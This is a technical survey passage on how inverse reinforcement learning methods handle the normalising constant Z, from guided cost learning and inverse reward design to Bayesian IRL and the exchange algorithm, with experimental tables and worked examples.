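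Levine and Koltun present this as an advantage. They describe a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. Such a person optimises locally, so comparing the route with every other one would lead to the wrong conclusions. They acknowledge the drawback that when a demonstration really is the best of all possible motions, the method doesn't use this information.

Their first experiments used a simulated point moving on a plane and a simulated arm, with a reward that had a peak in the centre and four pits around it. They compared two versions of their method against maximum entropy on a grid and against OptV, which learns a value function instead of a reward. For each learned reward, they computed the best paths from 32 new starting points and measured how much true reward those paths lost.

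On the plane, both versions converged to the right behaviour even when the demonstrations were only locally optimal. Maximum entropy did not, no matter how many of these demonstrations it had. On the arm, the grid became too large with more than two links, and OptV's computing time grew exponentially with the number of links. The Laplace method's computing time grew much more slowly, with little loss of quality.

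They then fitted sixteen 13-second examples of human driving in a simulator, in three styles. The table compares the learned behaviour with held-out human drives. Times are seconds spent within two car lengths of another car.

| Style | Speed in km/h, learned / human | Time behind, learned / human | Time in front, learned / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.1 / 158.2 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 12.5 / 16.7 |
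| Evasive | 150.1 / 149.5 | 7.2 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 2.8 |
| Tailgater | 97.5 / 115.3 | 111.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 7.0 |

Levine and Koltun call the statistics similar, and the styles are easy to recognise, but the learned tailgater drove 18 km/h slower than the human one.

The approximation stayed in use for traffic. Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, note that earlier researchers had used it to infer drivers' rewards while treating other road users as obstacles that do not react. They extended it to two agents with separate rewards, such as a car and a pedestrian, each of which treats the other as a random part of its environment. The algorithm expands both rewards to second order around the observed paths and works backwards from the last time step, where each agent's choice of action follows a Gaussian distribution.

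### Relative entropy: sampling without a model

To use the Laplace formula, the observer must know how each control affects every later state. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn the game ball-in-a-cup, in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it. They had no accurate model of the ball and string, but they could record motions.

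Their method starts from a baseline policy, which gives each motion x a probability Q(x). It then picks the distribution closest to Q in KL divergence (relative entropy) among those that match the demonstrated features to within a small tolerance. This distribution is the softmax model with Q as the prior policy.

To fit θ, Boularias and colleagues estimate the expected features in the gradient by importance sampling from motions recorded under some policy π. The probability of a motion is the probability of the agent's actions multiplied by the probability of the physical outcomes. The outcome probabilities are the same under Q and π, so they cancel in the importance weight, which becomes

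(probability of the actions under the baseline / their probability under π) × exp(R(x, θ)).

The observer can therefore fit the reward without knowing any physics. Snoswell and colleagues later showed that their KL formulation covers both this method and maximum entropy.

Boularias and colleagues first compared the relative entropy method with maximum entropy, which had to learn the dynamics from samples, on two small problems with ten demonstrations each. Both methods did nearly as well as the expert on a racetrack with 5,100 states, where the only unknown in the dynamics was how often an action succeeds. On a 50-by-50 grid with random starting positions, maximum entropy learned a poor model of the dynamics and failed to find the reward at the goal. The relative entropy method found a reward close to the true one from only ten random trajectories.

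The ball-in-a-cup experiment used ten recorded human catches as demonstrations and a reward with 290 features. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the policy trained on the learned reward caught the ball every time, while a version of maximum margin planning needed more samples. The policy search began from slightly altered recordings of other human attempts, so the reward only had to guide it over a short distance.

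The method's weakness is that it draws its samples from one fixed policy. As θ changes, the softmax model moves away from that policy, so the number of samples needed can grow very quickly.

### Guided cost learning

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) adapts its sampling distribution as it learns. The method learns a cost, the negative of the reward, but the steps are easier to follow in terms of reward.

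1. Start with a controller that either acts at random or roughly follows the demonstrations.
2. Run it a few times on the robot and add the motions to a pool that holds all earlier ones.
3. Adjust the reward using small batches of demonstrations and pool motions. Each pool motion has weight exp(R(x, θ))/q(x), where q(x) is its average probability density under all the distributions that supplied the pool. The update raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of pool motions in proportion to their weights.
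4. Fit a linear model of the dynamics around the latest motions. Use it to change the controller so that expected reward plus entropy increases, but keep the KL divergence from the previous controller below a limit.
5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 moves the sampler towards the softmax distribution for the current reward, because that distribution maximises expected reward plus entropy. It is also the ideal proposal for estimating Z. Earlier methods solved the whole control problem again for every trial θ. This method alternates small updates to the reward and the controller, and produces a controller for the robot as well as a reward.

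The estimate of Z can be badly wrong if the sampler isn't updated as the reward changes. Suppose a motion is again one number u, the reward is −½(u − m)² with m unknown, and the person demonstrates u = 5. The true likelihood is highest at m = 5. But the sampler still draws from a bell curve around 0, and the largest of its 100 draws is about 2.5. The gradient in m is 5 minus the weighted average of the draws. This average cannot exceed 2.5, so the gradient is at least 2.5 and the fit raises m without limit. This moves the peak of the reward to where there are no samples, so the estimate of Z leaves the peak out.

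Adding the demonstration to the samples limits the problem. The estimate of Z then includes a term for the demonstration, so raising the demonstration's reward also raises the estimate, and the estimated likelihood is bounded above. As m grows, the demonstration dominates the weighted average and the gradient approaches zero. But m still drifts past 5, increasingly slowly, until the sampler adapts to the reward and produces motions beyond 5. The fit then lowers the reward of those motions, which brings m back.

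Finn and colleagues found that, with small batches, the objective often became unbounded unless they included the demonstrations in the samples used to estimate the normalising constant. Omitting them is the same mistake as leaving the chosen home out of the denominator in McFadden's method. The weights require the probability density of each demonstration, which is unknown for human demonstrations, so they fitted a Gaussian to the demonstrations and used its density.

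They checked these choices on a simulated point mass, with 40 demonstrations from a known distribution. When the weights used the true densities of the demonstrations, the learned motions had a KL divergence of 231 from the true ones, summed over 100 time steps. Estimating the densities raised the divergence to 273. Without the entropy term, the motions had the right mean but no variation.

Some earlier researchers suggested leaving out the division by q(x). When Finn and colleagues tried this, the motions had about the right mean but varied far too much. A simplified calculation suggests why. If the sampler follows exp(R), weighting its draws by exp(R) again gives an average under exp(2R). The fit then matches exp(2R), rather than exp(R), to the demonstrations, so the learned reward is half as steep as it should be. For a Gaussian, halving the steepness doubles the variance of the sampler's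 motions.

### Plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning and path integral inverse reinforcement learning, a similar method that samples near the demonstrations. The simulated tasks were steering around obstacles, reaching with a three-link arm and inserting a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm. All three methods used neural networks with about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters as rewards. Guided cost learning generally solved harder tasks than the other two. Giving the others more samples mostly did not help, because the samples still came from the same distribution.

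The team then taught a PR2 robot to place a dish gently in a rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another, using 20 to 30 demonstrations per task. An earlier hand-written reward for the dish task had made the robot move so forcefully that it cracked a plate. In the table, success at pouring is the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup. The last column shows results for a new controller trained from scratch on the learned reward.

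| Task | Relative entropy | Guided cost learning | Learned reward, new controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network reward | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network reward | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler reward | 0% | 0% | – |

The comparison supports moving the sampler, since both methods used similar numbers of samples to learn the reward (90 and 100 for the dish). But the fall from 84.7% to 34% shows that the pouring reward was reliable only near the motions the sampler had visited. Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the controller and discarding the reward in such cases. The controller is enough for a robot that has to pour almonds, but an observer needs the reward to learn what the person values.

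### Log Z as the bias of a classifier

Later the same year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) showed in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that guided cost learning is mathematically equivalent to a form of adversarial training. A generative adversarial network has a generator, which produces samples, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real data. Here the generator is the robot's controller and the real data are the demonstrations.

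With equal numbers of each, the best possible discriminator gives motion x a probability p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) of being a demonstration, where p is the density of the demonstrations and q that of the controller. Put the softmax model in place of p, and the discriminator's log odds are

R(x, θ) − log Z − log q(x).

Since log Z is the same for every motion, training can fit it as the classifier's bias, along with θ. The classification loss is lowest in Z when the predicted probability of being a demonstration, averaged over all the motions, is one half. Rearranging this condition gives the importance-sampling estimate of Z, with the demonstrations included among the samples. At that value of Z, the gradient of the classification loss in θ is the same as in guided cost learning. The generator's loss is the expected cost minus the entropy, up to a constant, so the generator does the same job as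 the controller in step 4.

Like the estimate it replaces, a learned bias cannot account for a kind of good motion that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the controller's motions, because the training data contain no evidence that Z should be larger.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, also uses a discriminator, but its purpose is to train a policy. According to *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Ho and Ermon deliberately skipped recovering a reward and did not analyse what their discriminator had learned.

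### Energy-based control

If the observer has a good model of the dynamics, as for a car on a road, there is no need to train a sampler. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, draw motions from the softmax model by Langevin dynamics, a form of MCMC. Each step moves the controls a little in the direction that raises the reward and adds random noise:

new u = u + (δ²/2) × (slope of R at u) + δ × noise,

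where δ is the step size. Like other forms of MCMC, the chain does not need Z. After 64 steps, the resulting motions supply the expectation in the gradient of θ.

Xu and colleagues tested this on two highway driving datasets, one with 44,000 trajectories from Massachusetts and one with 96,512 from US-101. They also tried an optimisation version that leaves out the noise and so searches for the single best motion. The table gives the error in the car's predicted position, in metres.

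| Method | Massachusetts, after 3 s | US-101, after 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.02 | 4.92 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.99 | 4.53 |
| GAIL | 0.98 | 2.36 |
| Optimisation by gradient descent | 0.66 | 2.14 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.64 | 1.86 |

The Laplace approximation was barely better than assuming that cars keep going straight at the same speed. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the approximation being inaccurate when cost functions are complex. But the optimisation version does not estimate Z accurately either, and it performed nearly as well as the sampling version. Both of those versions compare the demonstration with motions that the current reward favours, even if they are far from it, while the Laplace method considers only motions near the demonstration. This difference may explain more of the gap in performance than the accuracy of the estimate does.

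Short chains were less accurate. On the Massachusetts data, the error was 0.85 metres with two Langevin steps and 0.67 with 32. Training a second network to supply good starting motions gave the same 0.67 with eight steps. Using a neural network for the reward instead of a weighted sum of ten features also reduced the error, from 0.64 to 0.57.

### From guided cost learning to current methods

Researchers still use the maximum entropy model. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it with Z as an integral over trajectories, and *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses it over margin-based, Bayesian and adversarial alternatives because it allows for imperfect experts. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) uses it to infer a demonstrator's goal, with a separate Z for each goal. The Laplace formula and guided cost learning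 are now mostly part of the model's history. Rawat and Rust describe guided cost learning as the step that extended the model to high-dimensional continuous problems.

Adversarial methods followed, and many modern ones alternate between learning a reward that separates the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour and training the policy to do well under that reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training is often unstable and sensitive to its settings. Newer methods maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations directly. The log-likelihood equals the demonstrations' average total reward minus the soft value of the starting state, which is log Z when outcomes are certain.

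The basic version of these methods alternates one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward, as in guided cost learning but without the importance weights. It uses the policy's own motions as samples from the softmax model, so the gradient is biased if the policy lags behind the reward. The improvement step usually uses soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose neural networks estimate soft values. Some methods, such as IQ-Learn, learn only these values and derive the reward from them. This is faster, but the reward is less likely to remain valid when the dynamics change.

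Chen and colleagues limit how much the reward can change in each update, so that the policy can keep up. They prove that the new log-likelihood is at least an estimate made with the old policy, minus a penalty proportional to the largest change in reward. If the policy is exactly optimal at every step, choosing the reward that maximises this bound never lowers the likelihood.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With two actions, a discount of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty is about 111,000 times the largest change in reward, while the estimate can rise by at most 20 times that change. If the penalty is used as stated, the bound is always highest when the reward doesn't change. The practical algorithm, PIRO, uses a much smaller penalty that it adjusts as it goes, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

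The next table gives average scores over five runs on some of the simulated tasks. Each method had a single expert trajectory, except on the pen task, where each had ten. ML-IRL is the basic likelihood method.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
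| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | −9 | −251 | 254 |

PIRO's advantage is modest on the walking tasks, where the basic likelihood method already comes close to the expert, and much larger in the maze. The pen task remains far from solved. PIRO is also slow, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

These scores measure how well the policy imitates the expert, so they are weak evidence that the learned reward is right. Chen and colleagues tested the reward separately on two small problems. On a 7-by-7 grid, the learned reward closely matched the true one. In a simulated moon landing, they learned a reward in still air, then used it to train a new policy in wind. The new policy landed safely in most of the cases they show.

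## Inverse reward design: a designer's reward function as a noisy choice

An engineer who writes a reward function for a robot is also choosing from all the reward functions they could have written. Suppose the engineer wants the robot to reach a target quickly while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. The written reward works well in testing, but it has no penalty for lava because there is no lava at the test site. If the robot later comes across lava, following the written reward may take it straight through.

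In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the robot treat the written reward, which they call a proxy, as evidence about the true reward. They compare this to how people understand speech. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The robot likewise has to consider what else the designer could have written, and Z is the sum over those alternatives.

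### The model

Write θ for the weights of the true reward and w for the weights the designer wrote. Let φ(w) be the average features of the robot's behaviour in the training environment when it plans with w. The weighted sum θ·φ(w) is then the true reward that this behaviour earns. The model is

P(w | θ) = exp(βθ·φ(w)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = the sum of exp(βθ·φ(w′)) over all reward functions w′.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function the better the behaviour it produces in training scores on the true reward. The parameter β represents the designer's skill. They also assume that the designer expects the robot to follow the maximum entropy model from the taxi study, so the model contains one softmax inside another.

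Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one that takes four steps on dirt and one that takes two steps, one of them onto grass. The true reward is −1 per step, −g per grass cell and −ℓ per lava cell, with g and ℓ unknown. A designer with β = 1 can choose between only two reward functions, one that sends the robot along the dirt and one that sends it over the grass. Suppose the designer writes the first.

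| True grass penalty g | Weight of the dirt reward | Weight of the grass reward | Z | Probability of writing the dirt reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.73 |

The dirt route touches no grass, so the dirt reward has the same weight in both rows and all the evidence about g comes from Z. Neither route touches lava, so the lava penalty ℓ appears in no term and the written reward is equally probable for every ℓ. The robot learns that grass is probably bad and stays as uncertain about lava as before.

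Z also keeps the inference the same when a constant is added to a feature. Suppose the robot's grass counter reads two too high on every route. The weight of the dirt reward becomes exp(−4 − 2g), which is 55 times larger under g = 1 than under g = 3, so an observer who ignored Z would strongly favour g = 1, the lower penalty for grass. But every term of Z gains the same factor, exp(−2g), so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay at 0.27 and 0.73. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding any fixed vector to the features of every trajectory leaves the inference unchanged, because it doesn't change the robot's behaviour.

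### A planning problem in every term

Computing each term of Z(θ) requires φ(w′), which means solving a planning problem to find how the robot would behave in training under w′. For routes and motions, a single term of Z is easy to compute and the difficulty is the number of terms. Here each term is also hard to compute, and 50 features with only ten possible values for each weight would give 10⁵⁰ terms. But φ(w′) does not depend on θ, so a program can solve each planning problem once and reuse the answer for every θ it considers.

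The first of two approximations in the paper samples N reward functions wᵢ and adds the candidate θ to them, as if the designer could have written the true reward itself:

Ẑ(θ) = exp(βθ·φ(θ)) + the sum of exp(βθ·φ(wᵢ)) over the N samples.

After the first N planning problems, each new candidate θ costs one more, to find φ(θ).

The 2017 paper gives the first term as θ·φ(θ), without the exponential. This must be a misprint, because in the example with g = 1 the best route scores −3, and adding −3 to weights that total 0.068 would make Z negative. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the term as exp(βθ·φ(θ)).

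The team found in experiments that including the candidate helped. Hadfield-Menell suggests it helps because the largest term is a reasonable approximation to a sum of exponentials, and φ(θ) is by definition the best behaviour for θ. A random sample of reward functions can easily miss that behaviour. The extra term also keeps the estimated probability of the written reward from exceeding 1, since no behaviour can earn more under θ than the best one. Without this term, the inference could favour a θ just because every sampled reward function did badly under that θ, much as guided cost learning went wrong without the demonstrations. However, Ẑ may be too large, because the candidate counts as a full sample even though reward functions that lead to ideal behaviour may be very rare among those the designer could have written.

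### Pretending to have seen β demonstrations

The second approximation replaces the sum over reward functions with the constant over trajectories, which the backward recursion computes on a road map. Call this constant Z_T(θ). The posterior becomes

P(θ | w) ∝ P(θ) × (exp(θ·φ(w)) / Z_T(θ))^β.

The fraction in brackets is the probability that the maximum entropy model gives to a demonstration with features φ(w). Raising it to the power β multiplies the probabilities of β such demonstrations. So the robot plans once with the written reward, records the features of its own behaviour, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour β times. β is larger when the designer is assumed to be more skilled, so the behaviour then counts as more demonstrations.

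In the two-route example, this approximation is exact at β = 1 but not at β = 5. A designer with β = 5 would almost certainly write the dirt reward whether g were 3 or 10, so the choice hardly distinguishes the two values. The approximation instead uses the probability of five demonstrations by someone with β = 1, who would take the grass route 27% of the time if g were 3. Five dirt routes in a row have a probability of 0.21 under g = 3 and 0.998 under g = 10, so the approximation favours the harsher penalty by nearly 5 to 1.

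### Acting on the posterior

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still cross it. If the prior for the lava weight is symmetric around zero, lava has an expected reward of zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross it whenever that is the shorter way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. They sample a set of reward functions from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

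A constant added to a reward function cancels out of the likelihood, so approximate inference leaves each sampled reward function with an arbitrary constant. This causes trouble for risk-averse planning, because the "worst" reward function may just be the one with the lowest constant. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" for this reason, and that the cause took a long time to find.

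The remedy is to measure every reward function from a common reference point. The team tried the robot's starting position, the average features of its training behaviour, and log Z_T, which when subtracted turns each trajectory's reward into its log-probability. The reference point determines what the robot does when it is very unsure. With the starting position it tends to stay where it is, and with the training features it tries to repeat its training behaviour. The training features worked best in a preliminary comparison. Taking the worst case separately at each step was much more reliable than taking it over the whole trajectory, which requires a single sampled reward function to assign pessimistic values to every terrain at once.

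### Lavaland

Lavaland is a simulated grid with four kinds of cell: dirt, grass, target and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered lava under each approximation and compared this with the rate for a robot that took the proxy literally.

The experiment had four versions. In the first, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. In the second, it had two sensors whose readings always matched in training, but in testing lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. This imitates reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way the designer did not intend.

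The other two versions had no lava feature. Each terrain produced 50-dimensional readings from its own Gaussian distribution. The intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the proxy was a linear reward fitted to 1,000 sampled readings of these three terrains. In the other, a classifier labelled each cell as one of the three, and the proxy gave the cell the intended reward for its label.

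The team published the lava rates only as bar charts without printed values, with axes that go up to 40% of runs for the first two versions and 80% for the others. The robot using inverse reward design avoided the lava in the first version and visited the deceptive cells less often in the second. Results were much the same with the linear reward on raw readings. The classifier version was much harder for every method. Because the classifier labels each cell separately, it was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target, and the literal robot would then head for that cell. The inference also did worse, because the labels are not a linear function of the readings.

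The paper does not conclude which approximation to Z is better. The experiment also does not test the model of the designer, because no person wrote a reward. In the first two versions, the proxy was drawn at random. The results support the combination of inference and worst-case planning, since lava would look neutral on average under the posterior alone.

### A small menu

Z is a short sum if the designer has few options. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to pick the best reward function from a small menu, and repeat this with new menus. Z then has one term for each item on the menu. It is the exact constant and needs no correction like McFadden's, because the designer chooses only from the menu. The program works out the robot's behaviour under a pool of reward functions in advance, so it does no planning while the designer answers.

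A series of small menus can also reveal more than a free choice. In one example, a shopper wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight leg. The best flight in training is a nonstop one for $7. If the shopper can write any reward function, they will write one that picks this flight, which leaves their dislike of overnight legs unknown. Choosing between a reward function that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight would reveal it. The program builds each menu one reward function at a time, adding the one it expects to make the designer's answer most informative about θ.

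Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers who chose among 100 flights or guided a robot around a 10-by-10 grid. They measured how much true reward the robot lost in new environments. Larger random menus did better on the first question, but after as few as five questions a smaller menu did better than repeatedly offering all 10,000 reward functions. In another test, with five-item menus, chosen menus did clearly better than random ones, and building them one item at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random menus.

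The simulated designers followed the softmax model with β = 0.5, and the inference assumed the same value, so these results do not show how well the method would work with real people. The method also cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent from training, so no menu would reduce the uncertainty about the lava penalty.

### One environment at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, reduced the designer's work. The designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, without worrying about the others. The robot multiplies the probabilities of these choices to get a posterior over one common θ. Each environment has its own Z, which the team estimates by averaging the weights of randomly sampled reward functions and solving a planning problem for each one, so dividing the task does not reduce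 the computation needed for Z.

Designing a separate reward for each environment did help people. In studies with 30 participants on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated seven-joint arm, each person saw a desired path and moved sliders until the robot followed it. Separate design took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all the environments together, and the robot lost 69.8% less true reward in new environments. Some of this gain could have come from the inference, so Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single reward. Separate design still did significantly better.

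In follow-up experiments on a wider range of grid worlds, the savings fell to 25.7% of the time and 43.6% of the lost reward. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. The two approaches did about equally well when environments contained only two types or all five.

### Limits and recent work

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that planning is the bottleneck in their inference. They also warn that the inference cannot work well unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. If Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no linear reward would come close to the true one. Their model treats a designer's mistakes as independent noise, but real designers may consistently make the same mistake. A worst-case planner also avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell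 and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important part of the solution.

Recent methods repair a faulty proxy or train an agent to be robust to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a hand-written proxy, with tests on a grid world, pandemic control and traffic control. The method assumes that the proxy tends to overestimate the true reward, but it still outperformed other repair methods when this assumption failed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent for the worst case over a set of proxies that correlate with the true reward. This does not require assigning probabilities to the proxies, so it does not need a Z over reward functions.

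## A robot taught by hand: four treatments of the constant compared

When a person guides a robot arm through a task, Z(θ) is an integral over every motion they could have shown. Hoegerman and Losey sorted earlier methods in robotics by how they handle this integral. Some ignore it, some estimate it from random motions, and some replace it with its largest term. Hoegerman and Losey borrowed a fourth treatment from statistics, in which simulated motions make the constants cancel, and compared all four with simulated and real teachers.

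### The cup

In their working example, a robot can hold a cup at any angle s from 0 radians (horizontal) to π/2 radians (vertical). The person demonstrates one angle, and the robot has to infer which of two reward functions the person has in mind:

- The horizontal reward is −5(s + 1), which is highest at s = 0.
- The vertical reward is −(π/2 − s), which is highest at s = π/2.

Suppose the two rewards are equally likely beforehand, β = 1, and the person holds the cup horizontally. The demonstration then has weight exp(−5) = 0.0067 under the horizontal reward and exp(−π/2) = 0.21 under the vertical one. The treatments differ in what they divide these weights by.

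| Treatment of Z | Divisor, horizontal reward | Divisor, vertical reward | Probability of the horizontal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.00135 | 0.79 | 95% |
| Ignored | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| Largest term | 0.0067 | 1 | 83% |

A robot that ignores Z concludes that the person wants the cup vertical, even though the person held it horizontally. It would conclude the same whatever angle the person held the cup at, because the horizontal reward never rises above −5 and the vertical one never falls below −1.57. The error gets worse if the robot assumes a more careful person, which means a higher β. At β = 5, the probability it gives the horizontal reward falls to about one in 28 million.

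### When the robot can ignore Z

Hoegerman and Losey asked when Z is the same for every θ, so that the robot can safely drop it. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that θ has length one, and concluded that the features of all possible motions must form a sphere centred on zero. This is slightly too strict, because a solid ball would also work. The features only have to be spread evenly in every direction, so that turning θ doesn't change Z.

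Real tasks rarely meet the condition. If the features are the arm's height and the cup's tilt, one motion can keep both near zero and another can make both large, so the features are not evenly spread around zero.

In the cup example, much of the error comes from the constant −5 in the horizontal reward, which has no effect on behaviour. If we shift each reward function so that its best angle scores 0, ignoring Z gives 83%, the same as replacing Z with its largest term. This always holds, because dividing by the largest weight is the same as subtracting the highest reward.

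### What the maximum leaves out

Z depends on the width of the peak as well as its height. The weight falls by a factor of e within 0.2 radians of the best angle under the horizontal reward, but takes a full radian to do so under the vertical reward. A person who wants the cup horizontal will therefore show an angle very close to 0, while one who wants it vertical will be less precise. This makes a demonstration at exactly 0 stronger evidence for the horizontal reward than the peak heights alone suggest.

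The horizontal peak is five times narrower. Using the maximum makes the odds wrong by a factor that approaches five as β rises. At β = 1 the factor is only four, because the wider peak does not fit within the range of possible angles. The Laplace approximation accounts for the width through its curvature term.

Hoegerman and Losey prove that the error from using the maximum vanishes as β grows. Their proof treats the best motion as a single point among N others, so it does not account for the width of the peak. The result still holds for typical demonstrations, because at a high β the evidence is so strong that a factor of five hardly changes the probability. With the cup horizontal and β = 5, the exact probability is 99.99%, and using the maximum gives 99.96%.

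But the factor of five stays in the odds, and it matters when the evidence is balanced. If the person tilts the cup by 15 degrees, the maximum gives each reward function a probability of 50% at every β. The correct probability of the horizontal reward is 80% at β = 1 and approaches 83% as β rises. Such demonstrations become rare as β rises. A person who wants the cup horizontal tilts it by 15 degrees or more 27% of the time at β = 1 and 0.1% at β = 5.

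### Random motions or the maximum

The sampling treatment replaces Z with the average weight of uniformly drawn motions. It can do this because the volume of the space of motions is the same for every θ and cancels. In the cup example with ten random angles, Hoegerman and Losey found that sampling was more accurate at low β and using the maximum was more accurate at high β.

At β = 0.5 the weights vary little, so ten random angles estimate Z to within about a third for the horizontal reward and 7% for the vertical one. Using the maximum instead gets the odds wrong by a factor of 2.8. At β = 25 the horizontal peak is only 1/125 of a radian wide. Ten random angles all miss it about 95% of the time, and a typical estimate of Z is too small by a factor of about 25,000. The maximum is wrong by a factor of only five.

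The β at which the maximum becomes better depends on the task. Finding the maximum also takes computation, since the robot has to plan the best motion for every θ it considers.

### A random walk over rewards

With two reward functions, the robot can compute both probabilities directly. With a continuum of reward functions, it needs MCMC. Ramachandran and Amir proposed this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They treated an expert's actions as evidence about the reward and sampled reward functions from the posterior using a random walk called PolicyWalk.

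In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the expert can expect after taking it. Computing Q for a new reward function normally means solving a planning problem. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, saves time by keeping the best policy for the current reward function and revising it only when a step of the walk makes another policy better. They also proved that a robot imitating the expert can plan with the average of the sampled rewards, because the resulting policy loses the least value on average over the posterior.

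Each observed action has its own normalising constant, which is a sum over the actions available in that state and depends on the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir merge these constants with P(x) and drop them all, arguing that the walk needs only ratios of probabilities. That argument is valid only for P(x). Taken literally, their posterior with a uniform prior is highest when every state has the maximum reward, whatever the expert did, because raising a reward never lowers any Q. Their experiments recovered rewards better than an earlier algorithm, so their program may have included the constants even though their formula omits them.

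The constants would have been easy to include, since a state usually has only a few actions. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) runs a similar walk on a grid with four actions per state and sums the four terms exactly. Its program also infers how many experts produced the data. Given 20 demonstrations from two kinds of expert, it sorted them all correctly in 134 seconds. Most of its computing time goes into planning.

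For a robot arm, Z(θ) is not a short sum, so the factor Z(θ)/Z(θ′) in the Metropolis–Hastings ratio is hard to compute. K independent demonstrations raise this factor, and any error in it, to the power K. For three demonstrations with the cup tilted by 15 degrees, the correct probability of the horizontal reward is 98%, but the treatment that uses the maximum still gives 50%.

### The exchange algorithm

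Murray and colleagues found a way to run the walk without computing Z at all. Their exchange algorithm simulates new data under the proposed reward function. For a single demonstration x, each step works as follows:

1. Propose a new θ′ near the current θ.
2. Draw a motion w from the softmax model with reward parameters θ′.
3. Compute the ratio a below, and accept θ′ with probability a, or with certainty if a is above 1.

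a = [exp(βR(x, θ′)) P(θ′)] / [exp(βR(x, θ)) P(θ)] × exp(βR(w, θ)) / exp(βR(w, θ′)).

The last factor replaces Z(θ)/Z(θ′). It is an importance-sampling estimate of that ratio from a single draw, because averaging it over motions drawn under θ′ gives

sum over w of [exp(βR(w, θ′)) / Z(θ′)] × exp(βR(w, θ)) / exp(βR(w, θ′)) = Z(θ)/Z(θ′).

As we have seen, approximating this ratio usually makes the chain converge to the wrong distribution. Here it does not. To see why, consider two products:

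A = P(θ) P(x | θ) P(w | θ′) and B = P(θ′) P(x | θ′) P(w | θ).

In A, the demonstration comes from θ and the simulated motion from θ′. In B, the demonstration comes from θ′ and the simulated motion from θ, and this exchange gives the algorithm its name. Each product contains one factor of 1/Z(θ) and one of 1/Z(θ′), so both constants cancel in the ratio B/A, which equals a.

If the chain is already distributed according to the posterior, the probability that it moves from θ to θ′ by way of w is proportional to A × min(1, B/A), which is the smaller of A and B. The probability that it moves from θ′ to θ by way of the same w is proportional to B × min(1, A/B), which is also the smaller of A and B. Moves in the two directions therefore balance for every w, and so overall. This property, called detailed balance, is the standard condition for a chain to keep the posterior as its distribution.

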